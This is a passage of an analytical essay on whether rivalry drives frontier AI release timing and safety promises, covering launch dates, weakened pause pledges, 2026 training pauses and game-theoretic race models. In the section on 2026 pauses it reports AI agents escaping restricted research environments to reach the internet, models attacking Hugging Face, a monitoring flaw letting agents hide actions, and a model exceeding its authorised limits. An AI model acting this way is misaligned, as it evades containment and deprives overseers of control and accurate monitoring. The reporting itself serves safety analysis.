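The episode is good evidence that a safety result can stop a launch even when a company is under pressure. Bloomberg reported the scare within about three months, so Anthropic did not invent it later to improve its reputation. The ten-day figure comes from the later account, for which Anthropic's staff gave interviews.

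It is harder to judge how much Anthropic gave up by delaying. Ten days is about a fifth of a typical lead on Epoch's index, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet had no lead to lose. It scored 141.8, slightly below the 142.7 of o1, which led from December until late March. Anthropic would have given up more if the model had been clearly the best available or if the delay had lasted months, and the episode doesn't show what the company would have done in either case.

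The trial also finished very late. If it had finished a month earlier, Anthropic could have studied the problem without postponing anything. Dave Orr, the company's head of safeguards, compared its work to driving along a cliff road "at 75 instead of 25", which leaves less time to react to a warning.

### Altman's answer to DeepSeek

OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, responded to DeepSeek's R1 with an unusually direct statement about release dates. On 28 January 2025, he called R1 impressive for its price and wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases", according to BGR's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Responds To DeepSeek Hype*. Business Standard's *DeepSeek's AI model impresses, but OpenAI's Sam Altman promises better* reports that he also said OpenAI would mostly keep to its research plans.

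So Altman was promising to change when OpenAI launched its models, not its research. He did not say which launches he would bring forward or by how long. BGR guessed that he meant o3, a reasoning model OpenAI had already unveiled. Epoch AI dates the release of o3-mini, a smaller version, to 31 January, three days after the post. OpenAI can't have trained o3-mini in three days, so R1 could have affected only its launch date. OpenAI released the full o3 on 16 April, nearly four months after unveiling it.

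Altman also had reason to sound quick and confident, since R1 had just made investors doubt the spending plans of companies like his. His post is strong evidence that he wanted people to know OpenAI would respond, but weaker evidence that OpenAI released any particular model early.

### The "code red" of December 2025

Google's Gemini 3 produced a clearer case. Three years after Google's code red over ChatGPT, Altman declared one of his own.

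| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 November 2025 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.1 |
| 18 November | Google releases Gemini 3 Pro |
| 1 December | Altman sends staff the "code red" memo |
| 9 December | Target date for GPT-5.2, according to The Verge's sources |
| 11 December | OpenAI releases GPT-5.2 |

In the memo, Altman called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT, according to a person familiar with it cited in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). He wanted the chatbot to be faster, more reliable, more personal and able to answer a wider range of questions. To free staff for this, OpenAI postponed advertising, AI agents for health and shopping, and a personal assistant called Pulse, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Becker's Hospital Review's *OpenAI’s ‘code red’ forces slowdown in health AI agents*.

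Pressure from Google therefore delayed several OpenAI products while hurrying another, and it may also have slowed longer-term research. Keegan, in *OpenAI races to release updated ChatGPT in response to Gemini*, also relays a Journal report that Altman told teams to pause work on the Sora video app and on artificial general intelligence. A literal pause on artificial general intelligence seems unlikely, since OpenAI was still training large models. But moving people from long-term research to a current product is a plausible response to a rival, and it would delay the next generation of models.

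OpenAI hurried the release of GPT-5.2, though its executives denied that Gemini 3 was the reason. Sun (2025) cites a report in The Verge that OpenAI had planned to launch the model later in December and moved the date up to the 9th. An extract in Briefly's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 'code red' response to Google is coming next week* says that OpenAI moved the date because of pressure from competitors and that the model was already "ready to be released". Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025) reports that executives told reporters it would be wrong to see the model as a response to Gemini 3, because they had been working on it for many months. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's consumer products, said the code red had helped with the release but was "not the reason it is coming out this week in particular", according to Kahn's *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*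 (2025).

Both accounts can be right about when OpenAI built the model. Kahn reports that companies including Notion, Box and Shopify had been trying it for several weeks, so OpenAI must have finished it before the memo. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*, reports that Altman said in the memo that a new reasoning model, due the following week, had already beaten Gemini 3 in internal tests. OpenAI could not have started work on GPT-5.2 in response to Gemini 3, which Google had released less than a month earlier.

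The Verge's sources and Simo disagree only about the launch date. If OpenAI originally meant to launch after 11 December but before the end of the month, it moved the date by at most 20 days. The Verge's sources were anonymous, and Simo had an obvious interest in denying that her company was rattled. Still, it would be ordinary for a company to move the launch of a finished product by a week or two during an emergency over that product's main rival.

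These accounts contain no evidence that OpenAI cut GPT-5.2's safety tests to meet the release date. Simo said the company releases models only when it is confident that staff have followed its safety procedures. Customers spent weeks using the model, which helped find faults in everyday work but did not test for catastrophic risks.

OpenAI's spending plans had also made it more sensitive to Google's launch. Keegan puts its commitments at $1.4 trillion and suggests Altman feared the company could not pay for them if ChatGPT fell out of favour. Those commitments are a bet on scale that depends partly on customers staying with ChatGPT.

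Altman later said that Gemini 3 had hurt ChatGPT less than he had feared and that he expected to end the code red by January, according to Windows Central's *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT*. By then GPT-5.2 was out and had scored 153.8 on Epoch's index, against 153.4 for Gemini 3 Pro. A company can therefore bring a launch forward because of a threat that turns out to be small.

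Google's 2022 code red may have had a larger effect. Pichai said in a 2025 interview quoted by Goldman that "in a different world" Google would probably have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line", because the chatbot still had many problems. It isn't clear whether he was counting from ChatGPT's launch or from Bard's. If he meant ChatGPT's, Bard reached the public at roughly that time anyway.

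### Launches on the same day

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex the same day. Epoch AI also gives Claude Opus 4.1 and gpt-oss, a pair of OpenAI models with open weights, the same release date, 5 August 2025. This timing looks like evidence that each company tracks the other's release plans, though some same-day releases will happen by chance.

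If one company launches models on *a* days and another on *b* days, spread at random over D working days, the expected number of shared dates is

a × b / D

Epoch's table lists about ten launch dates for OpenAI and nine for Anthropic in the year to June 2026, and the two companies share two of those dates. If each had picked its dates independently and at random from the year's 261 working days, the expected number of shared dates would be 10 × 9 / 261, or about 0.34, and the chance of two or more would be about 5%.

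Shared launch dates are weaker evidence that the companies coordinate or react to each other than they seem, because 15 of the 19 launch dates fell on a Tuesday or a Thursday. Allowing for each company's favourite days raises the expected number of shared dates to about 0.56 and the chance of two or more to about 11%. The coincidence is even less surprising than these figures suggest, because people notice matching dates first and calculate the odds afterwards. With many companies launching models, some pair of them will share a date quite often.

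A fair test of whether rivalry affects release dates would choose the companies and the period in advance. It would also count releases that nearly coincided. For example, DeepSeek released its V4 models on 24 April 2026, a day after OpenAI released GPT-5.5. The test would also have to allow for other reasons to launch at the same time, such as avoiding holidays.

The February pair also fits the idea of a race better than the August pair. In August, Anthropic's release was a modest update that it sold, while the other was a pair of models that anyone could download. The February models were close competitors, with scores of 155.6 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 155.9 for GPT-5.3-Codex. A company with a finished model has good reason to launch it on the same day as a close rival's, so that the rival doesn't get all the attention. But if either company moved its launch to match the other's, it had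 already built the model by then.

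## Promises to slow down, and the pauses of 2026

A promise to hold back becomes harder to keep as a rival gets closer. If competition sets the pace of AI, we would expect companies to weaken their promises when rivals advance, whereas at least some promises should survive if each company sets its own pace. OpenAI and Anthropic have both made such promises, and both paused some of their work in 2026.

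### OpenAI's offer to help a rival

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of building artificial general intelligence (AGI) would become a race with no time for safety precautions. If "a value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI said it would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

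OpenAI's offer to help a competitor win was unusual, but OpenAI kept the right to judge whether a rival was careful enough and how likely it was to succeed. The offer doesn't cover careless rivals, and it works badly in a close race. Suppose two careful laboratories both made this promise, and each had a 60% chance of building AGI within two years. Each would have to stop competing and help the other. In practice the clause could work only for a laboratory that was clearly behind, and OpenAI wrote in the same Charter that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities".

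*Planning for AGI and beyond*, the 2023 essay in which Altman defended early releases, still listed the Charter's clause, along with OpenAI's cap on investors' returns, as a way of keeping the company's incentives in line with a good outcome. The new principles OpenAI published in April 2026 leave the clause out. Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* calls this a 180-degree shift, which is too strong because the Charter, including the clause, was still on OpenAI's website in June. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* describes a change of focus towards sharing the economic benefits of AI. Still, the offer had become relevant by the time OpenAI left it out, because OpenAI now had a close competitor, Anthropic, that also claimed to put safety first.

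### Did Anthropic promise to stay behind?

Anthropic published *Core views on AI safety* on 8 March 2023, the month Claude went public. It wrote that AI might change the world as much as the industrial and scientific revolutions had, perhaps starting within a decade, and that it wasn't confident this would go well. A company with those beliefs has a reason to study the most capable models and a reason not to speed up their development. In the forum discussion *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, one reader relayed an employee's account that Anthropic wanted to stay "near the front of the pack" so that its research remained relevant, but not at the very front, "to avoid accelerating race-dynamics".

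Critics say Anthropic went back on this. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, sets out the claim that the company's leaders repeatedly gave early investors, staff and others the impression that it would not push the frontier and would release only "second-best" models. Anthropic then released Claude 3 Opus and later models that it described as advancing the frontier, without clearly acknowledging a change of policy. Defenders reply that Anthropic's actual statements were closer to a promise to stay at the frontier than to stay behind it.

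The evidence for a promise is mostly people's memories of private conversations. If several people came away with the same impression, Anthropic's leaders probably said something to that effect, but they may have been describing a plan they felt free to change.

Whether Anthropic kept to such a plan depends on how one measures the frontier. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, Claude 3 Opus barely passed GPT-4, and Anthropic's later models have rarely set records, so by this measure the company has mostly stayed a little behind OpenAI. The forum reader suggested an even looser standard, under which Claude could be ahead of every public model as long as other laboratories had better unreleased ones, but outsiders could never check whether a company was following it.

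By November 2026, Amodei was openly arguing that being in front has advantages. The second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier* describes what he calls a "Race to the Top". When Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, some candidates take jobs there because of it. Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic, and those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He thinks this works best for the leading company, though it also works to some extent for companies that are behind.

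The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz used that concession against him in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He argued that if Anthropic can improve its rivals' behaviour from second place, it has less need to race for first, and that its racing pushes them to build superintelligence faster as well as to adopt better practices. If the employee's account from 2023 was accurate, Anthropic had once found a similar argument persuasive.

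### Promises with an exception for rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's policy for models that could cause severe harm, such as by helping someone make biological weapons. When OpenAI revised it in April 2025, it added an exception. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company "may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". OpenAI said it would first meet four conditions:

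- rigorously confirm that the risks had really changed
- publicly acknowledge the adjustment
- assess that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- keep its own safeguards at a more protective level, presumably than the rival's

Fortune (2025) reported that critics had singled out this exception. The promise of a public announcement is valuable because it lets outsiders see whether OpenAI has lowered its standards. But the condition about overall risk is easier to meet than it looks, because if one company's model already helps people do something dangerous, a second such model may add little. OpenAI could then relax its rules and truthfully report that the total risk had hardly changed. A company that launches a chatbot because a similar one is already on the market reasons the same way.

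The last condition would stop two companies with this policy from undercutting each other's standards. A third company without such a policy could still lead both to lower their standards to just above its own.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires stronger safeguards as models reach set levels of capability and risk. It used to include a pledge to pause development if the safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Leads now typically last only weeks, so a company that waits for a significant lead before pausing may never have one.

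These revisions are what one would expect if competition sets the pace. The wording is better evidence than the timing, because both companies explicitly made their caution depend on what competitors do. OpenAI added its exception within three months of DeepSeek's release of R1, but it named no competitor, so the timing may be a coincidence. A company without rivals might also regret an old promise to pause, because the promise has no effect until its models are strong enough to be dangerous and profitable, and pausing then would mean giving up a lot of profit.

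### What the companies stopped in 2026

| Company and month | What it held back | Trigger | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some training of its newest models | Its models' attack on Hugging Face in July | Two weeks, and longer for its largest run |
| Anthropic, August | Higher-risk training environments | It had found similar, less severe incidents of its own | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | A research model gained limited internet access | 11 days, until 1 October |
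| OpenAI, September | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Safety concerns from internal testing | No new date when the news came out |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | No incident, according to Amodei | At least six weeks, until January |

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was also moving resources to safety work. *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported that releases would slow as well as development. The two-week pause covered reinforcement learning that prepared models for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic described its own pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August. It had stopped using some training environments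 and halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities.

More is known about what OpenAI did during its second pause. Teams of AI agents tried to break out of the company's restricted research environments, and some succeeded. The Tribune quotes OpenAI as saying that agents moved between systems and reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI repaired the flaws, improved its monitoring and barred its research models from the internet before resuming training.

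OpenAI decided for itself when the work was good enough to resume training. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a pilot review earlier in the year by METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had found several new weaknesses. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups that it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this by late October, three weeks after training resumed.

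OpenAI cancelled the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to Moveable Feed's *The AI Pause That Should Change the Question* (2026). Reuters, relaying a Wall Street Journal report, said the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do. The cancellation is a clearer example of a safety result overriding a release date than Anthropic's ten-day delay of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because OpenAI gave up the planned launch altogether.

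When a developer cancels a release instead of pausing training, customers and competitors can't use the model, but the developer has still built it and can learn from it. Withholding GPT-6.1 should have relieved some of the pressure on rivals if releases are what push them, but made little difference if they are following their own plans to scale up. Any relief may have been small, since newspapers reported that OpenAI had a newer model than the one on sale.

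The delay Anthropic announced in November applies to pretraining. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company mainly wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, or how well the model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to safety and security, that more than 100 other employees were following, and that Anthropic had dealt with over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei admitted that it would make up for part of the delay, though by no means all of it.

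### Amodei's plan and the replies to it

In July 2026, an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" asked for a slower pace. Amodei (2026) took up the phrase that September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, where he gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. First, since about the summer, AI had been helping to build its own successors, and progress had become drastically faster. Second, the attack on Hugging Face had convinced him that a group of AI agents with similar faults but greater abilities could cause a catastrophe. He thought that within 6 to 12 months, such a group might be able to take over a large share of the computers on the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

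He had opposed calls for a pause in 2023 because he saw no good answer to the question "what would you do with the extra time?" Models were then too weak to deceive anyone in earnest or to act on their own, so researchers could learn little from them about controlling stronger systems. He now thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Pacing, he wrote, did not mean halting training. It meant giving companies enough time to make each model safe, in three steps:

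1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators continuous access, much like an employee's, so that they can check its training as well as its finished models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Amodei noted that some agreements between companies would be legally difficult without government help, because competition law limits what rivals may agree on.

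Altman wrote that he agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development and that this had been a main topic at OpenAI for weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He also promised to let evaluators in. Musk replied, "Dario is right." Neither man endorsed the whole plan, as Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out. Musk soon added that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could choose not to release what they developed, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. If they did that, the scaling race would continue out of public view.

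Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

President Trump refused. "Whoever wins AI wins," he said, according to the newsletter writer Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI. But Trump's government accepted some of the less demanding ideas. It agreed to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and its White House Accord on Super Intelligence supported outside checks on companies. The heads of six technology companies signed the voluntary accord in late September.

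Companies have made more progress on inspection than on slowing down. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, though Mowshowitz argues that laboratories are giving them less access than employees have, partly to protect trade secrets. In October, Altman described to OpenAI's staff three pacing proposals that the industry had discussed. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that getting every frontier developer to agree on one would be hard.

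### Fourteen days alone, or ninety together

The essay of 30 November indicates more exactly how much competition limits Anthropic's caution. Amodei wants a law that would make companies wait before using a much more capable model to improve its successors, and he suggests 60 to 90 days at first. Without such a law, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier. The two rules aren't identical, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) notes that Anthropic may lengthen its own wait. But Amodei evidently thinks a company can wait four to six times as long if its competitors have to do the same.

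The effect of a wait depends on how quickly one model follows another. If a company needs T days to develop each generation and then does nothing for w days, its speed falls to

T / (T + w)

of what it was. With six months between generations, a 14-day wait slows progress by about 7%. If AI shortened the interval to 30 days, the same wait would slow it by about a third, and a 90-day wait by three-quarters. Real slowdowns would be smaller, because researchers can continue with older models in the meantime. So Anthropic's rule costs it little at the present pace and would matter more if AI began to improve itself very quickly.

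Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that if humans lose control of AI after six more generations, six waits of 14 days would postpone this by 84 days, which he considers hopelessly inadequate. By the same count, the wait that Amodei wants a law to require would gain 360 to 540 days.

The six-week training delay is a larger sacrifice. Amodei called it "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Epoch's figures support him. In September, Anthropic's best model was about 52 days of progress behind OpenAI's. If OpenAI kept up its recent rate while Anthropic stood still for 42 days, the gap would grow to about 94 days. Anthropic isn't standing still, so the gap should grow by less, but the company still accepted a risk of falling further behind.

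In November, Anthropic held back more than its own written policy required. The company had weakened that policy in February, so it no longer had to pause if it lacked a significant lead. Its restraint is difficult to explain if competition leaves companies no choice.

### Could one company stop alone?

Anthropic's delay was less unilateral than it looks, because OpenAI was under similar pressure. In August, both companies had interrupted some training after their models broke into other organisations' systems, and each could expect the other to lose time. OpenAI said its September pause came at "a real competitive cost", but it lasted only 11 days. In the two months before Anthropic announced its delay, the heads of its main American rivals had publicly favoured a slower pace.

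Anthropic could also afford to wait. UA.News reports that 11 days before the announcement, it had raised $81.3 billion in the largest stock market listing in history. In September, EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) asked whether calls for a slowdown were about safety or strategy. A slowdown that covered everyone would benefit the leaders by giving them longer to profit from their existing models. This self-interest explains Amodei's support for a law better than it explains a delay that rivals were free to ignore.

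OpenAI responded within hours with a proposal but no delay of its own. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* praises commercial competition for driving progress and preventing a concentration of power. But Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people, and wanted companies to prove that they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), they argued that shared standards would keep more cautious laboratories from being disadvantaged. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* describes the same concern about companies that spend longer on testing.

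They suggested measuring the thresholds mainly by perplexity, which comes directly from the loss L that scaling laws predict:

perplexity = e^L

GPT-3's predicted loss of 2.00 corresponds to a perplexity of about 7.4, which means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 7.4 equally likely tokens. A loss of 1.96 corresponds to a perplexity of about 7.1. Because more training compute predictably lowers the loss, a limit on how low perplexity could go would work much like a limit on the size of pretraining runs. It would restrain the scaling race directly, regardless of what companies released.

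The proposal has large gaps. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Those gains have driven much of the progress since 2024.

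Amodei still considers a full pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Häggström thinks a company that may be about to destroy the world should stop whether or not its rivals do. He is among those who want OpenAI or Anthropic to stop unilaterally and raise awareness. Scott Alexander has argued against the idea, but Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, have defended it.

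They disagree partly about whether rivals would slow down too, and pauses of a few weeks are too short to settle the question. Amodei has said he will postpone the next training run again if security isn't good enough by January. Anthropic's restraint would face a harder test if OpenAI released a much stronger model before then.

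## What race models and experiments predict

In that situation, Anthropic would have to decide without knowing how strong OpenAI's next model was or whether OpenAI also meant to wait. Economists study such decisions by inventing simple races and working out how a sensible competitor would behave. They can then change one condition, such as what the competitors know about each other, and recalculate. Other researchers pay volunteers to compete in small races, or study contests between scientists, where the quality of work is easier to measure than in AI.

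### Why it can be dangerous to know a rival's strength

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first very powerful AI, and concludes that secrecy can make the race less dangerous. One might expect the opposite, because a team that can't see its rivals may assume the worst.

Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is

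c − s

and the team with the highest score wins. Precautions slow a team down, so a weaker team can beat a stronger one by taking fewer of them. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. If µ is large, differences in capability are usually too big for a weaker team to overcome by cutting safety.

Unlike referees, teams also care who wins. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The team doesn't mind losing to a successful rival if e is 0, but considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

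Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices where no team can gain by changing only its own. The table gives the winner's level of safety for three states of knowledge, then the risk of disaster when two teams race with µ = 2 and e = 1.

| What the teams know | Winner's safety (at most 1) | Risk if A has 1.2 and B has 1.0 | Risk if A has 1.2 and B has 0.1 | Average risk over all capabilities |
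|---|---|---|---|---|
| No team's capability, even their own | µ / (e × n) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | c / (e × n − e + 1) | 40% | 40% | 33% |
| Every team's capability | A's lead over B / e | 80% | 0% | 42% |

Team A wins every time. When it knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of 0.6, because B might be nearly as strong or stronger. When it knows that B's capability is 1.0, it cuts its safety level to 0.2, which gives it a score of exactly 1.0. B could then at best tie, and only by abandoning all precautions, which would make a disaster certain if B won. If A chose any higher safety level, B could win with some precautions still in place.

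But if B has only 0.1, A can take full precautions and still win, and knowing this removes the danger. Information still makes the two-team race more dangerous on average, because the lead is often narrow.

The results change with the assumptions. With five teams instead of two, the average risks are 60%, 67% and 67%, so the number of competitors matters far more than what they know. If skill matters little and the teams don't much mind losing (µ and e both 0.5), the risk is 67% for two teams that know each other's capability and 78% for two that know only their own. The risk is still lowest, at 50%, when the teams know neither.

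Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers in 2013 were close to knowing nothing in this sense, since they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Scaling laws later let laboratories estimate what their resources would achieve, at least in terms of loss, and releases let them see what their rivals had achieved. On this reading, scaling laws moved the industry from the first row of the table to the second, and releases moved it from the second to the third. In the example, the first step adds 33 percentage points to the average risk and the second adds about 8. If µ is 4 instead of 2, the first adds about 8 and the second about 15. Nobody has measured µ for the AI industry, so we can't tell from the calculation which mattered more, but it shows how both sides could be right about the same race.

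A release can teach rivals as well as inform them. If A's publications raised B's capability from 0.1 to 1.0, and each team could see the other's progress, the risk would rise from zero to 80%.

### When a rival gives up or keeps going

Economists have another reason to expect a clear lead to calm a race. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reviews patent-race models from the 1980s. In some of them, companies watch each other's progress, and those that fall behind become discouraged. Suppose a patent is worth $100 million and the remaining research costs $10 million. A company with a 30% chance of winning can expect $30 million and carries on, but a company with a 5% chance can expect only $5 million and should stop. A leader could therefore persuade others to give up by publishing impressive results.

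This theory fits large language models badly because a developer in second place can still earn a lot. A patent usually goes to one winner, but Anthropic has earned tens of billions of dollars a year while its best models were mostly slightly behind OpenAI's. Followers also benefit from falling costs. Other developers kept competing even during GPT-4's long lead.

More competition doesn't always mean more innovation, either. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* cites a 2005 paper by Aghion and colleagues for an "inverted U", in which innovation first rises with competition and then falls. A company with one close rival has a strong reason to innovate because it can pull ahead, but a company with many rivals may expect them to compete away the profits from any invention. So the AI companies that appeared after ChatGPT may not have made capabilities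 grow faster. The inverted U describes how much companies innovate, not how carefully, so a crowded industry could have both slower progress and shorter safety tests.

### Can two companies hold each other back?

Fudenberg and Koh built their race model in response to Amodei's September essay. They ask when two companies that care only about profit would slow down without a government forcing them to.

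In their race, each company chooses its speed at every moment, from 0 for a pause to 1 for full speed. Safety research advances at a constant speed g, which is less than 1. Nothing goes wrong while the more capable company stays within the limit that safety research has reached. Beyond that limit, a disaster could happen at any time and would permanently end both companies' profits. Each company's profits grow with its own capability, at a rate α, and shrink as its rival becomes more capable, at a lower rate β.

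What happens depends on λ, the rate at which disaster threatens two companies that race ahead from the safety limit:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint is not.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, the companies may either race or keep pace with safety research, and neither can gain by changing course alone.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, keeping pace is still an equilibrium, but racing regardless of the danger is not.

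Fudenberg and Koh give an example with g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, so the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. They set λ between the two, at 0.9. If the companies start level at the safety limit, each earns about 16% more when both keep pace than when both race. But a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing loses its lead and earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced too.

When λ is in the middle range, companies can sustain restraint by threatening to race permanently if either speeds up. A single fast move would then end the restraint, much as the release claim supposes ChatGPT did. But when λ is low, companies race without anyone starting it. Amodei thinks the models of 2023 were too weak to act on their own or seriously deceive anyone, which suggests that λ was low when OpenAI launched ChatGPT. If so, restraint between laboratories would probably have collapsed whoever moved first. The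 comparison is imperfect because Google had held LaMDA back for fear of damaging its own reputation, whereas the companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model face only a shared danger.

Secrecy makes cheating more attractive here, the opposite of its effect in *Racing to the Precipice*. If each company sees the other's models only after a delay L, a company that cheats by secretly going at full speed gains a lead of (1 − g) × L before its rival can respond. In the same example, with a constant danger of 0.9 and a discount rate of 3, which makes distant profits worth much less than immediate ones, keeping pace is worth 0.400 to each company. One unit of time is how long a company at full speed needs to gain one unit of capability. Cheating is worth 0.345 if the rival notices at once, 0.372 if the company can hide it for 0.2 units of time, and 0.410 if it can hide it for a whole unit. It becomes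 worth more than keeping pace at a delay of about 0.6 units.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their precautions once, so a team that knows its rival's strength can use that knowledge only to judge how little safety it can get away with. Companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model can keep changing speed, and knowing a rival's progress lets them catch and punish cheating. Armstrong and colleagues also acknowledged that secrecy can make it harder to build trust, and so to reach agreements. Information about rivals should therefore be more useful to companies that have agreed to slow down than to companies that haven't.

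Who receives the information also matters. Fudenberg and Koh point out that an embedded evaluator such as METR could reveal a company's progress before launch. This would shorten the delay without giving competitors a product to copy or customers to chase. A public launch also reveals progress, but by then the company has the model and has started selling it.

### What the theory behind the experiment predicts

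The competitors in both of these races calculate perfectly. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, instead modeled companies that copy whoever is doing best. Unsafe development is v times as fast as safe development, but with probability p it ends in a setback that wipes out everything the company has gained.

When the final prize is close and much larger than any earnings along the way, two thresholds matter. Companies as a group do better with safe development if

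p > 1 − 1/v

but safe development spreads by imitation only if

p > 1 − 1/(3v)

The 3 comes from how companies divide the prize. A safe company gets half the prize against another safe company and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe company that avoids a setback gets half against another unsafe company and all of it against a safe one. Its shares from the two matchups add up to three times the safe company's.

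If unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast, the thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between them, every company would be better off if all developed safely, but imitation leads them all to develop unsafely. Han and colleagues call this the dilemma zone and think regulation is needed there. Below 33%, companies gain more on average from unsafe development because the benefits of speed outweigh the setbacks. The researchers found the same pattern when a setback also hurt the other companies in the race, but the 33% threshold might be much lower if harm to people outside the race were counted.

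### How people behaved in a small AI race

Elias Fernández Domingos and Han tested a version of this race on volunteers they recruited online. Each volunteer played a company competing against one other company. In each round, both players chose simultaneously between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more in that round. They could see each other's previous choices and positions. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

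The volunteer who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and two who tied got 50 each. But a winner could then suffer a setback and lose all the points from the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had chosen it in half the rounds would have a 30% risk.

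Before collecting data, the researchers registered two main predictions. They expected people to choose safe development more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected people's taste for risk, measured by a choice of gambles, to affect how often they chose unsafe development. Neither prediction held. The 338 people in the main sample chose unsafe development 56% of the time at both levels of risk. Theory had suggested that the higher risk would matter much more. At one standard setting of the evolutionary version of the game, it cuts unsafe choices from 98% to 2%, according to *Humans Are More Diverse*, a follow-up study by Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026). Fernández Domingos and Han matched people's behaviour more closely after allowing for far more random choices.

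The rules may explain part of this failure. Against a rival who plays safe in all nine rounds, a volunteer who does the same earns 59 points. A single unsafe move wins the whole prize. When the maximum risk is 90%, that move carries only a 10% risk, so the volunteer earns about 99 points on average. The average is about 103 points with a 60% maximum and about 109 with a 10% maximum. The maximum risk therefore makes very little difference to someone who plays unsafe once to get slightly ahead, though it matters a great deal to someone who always plays unsafe.

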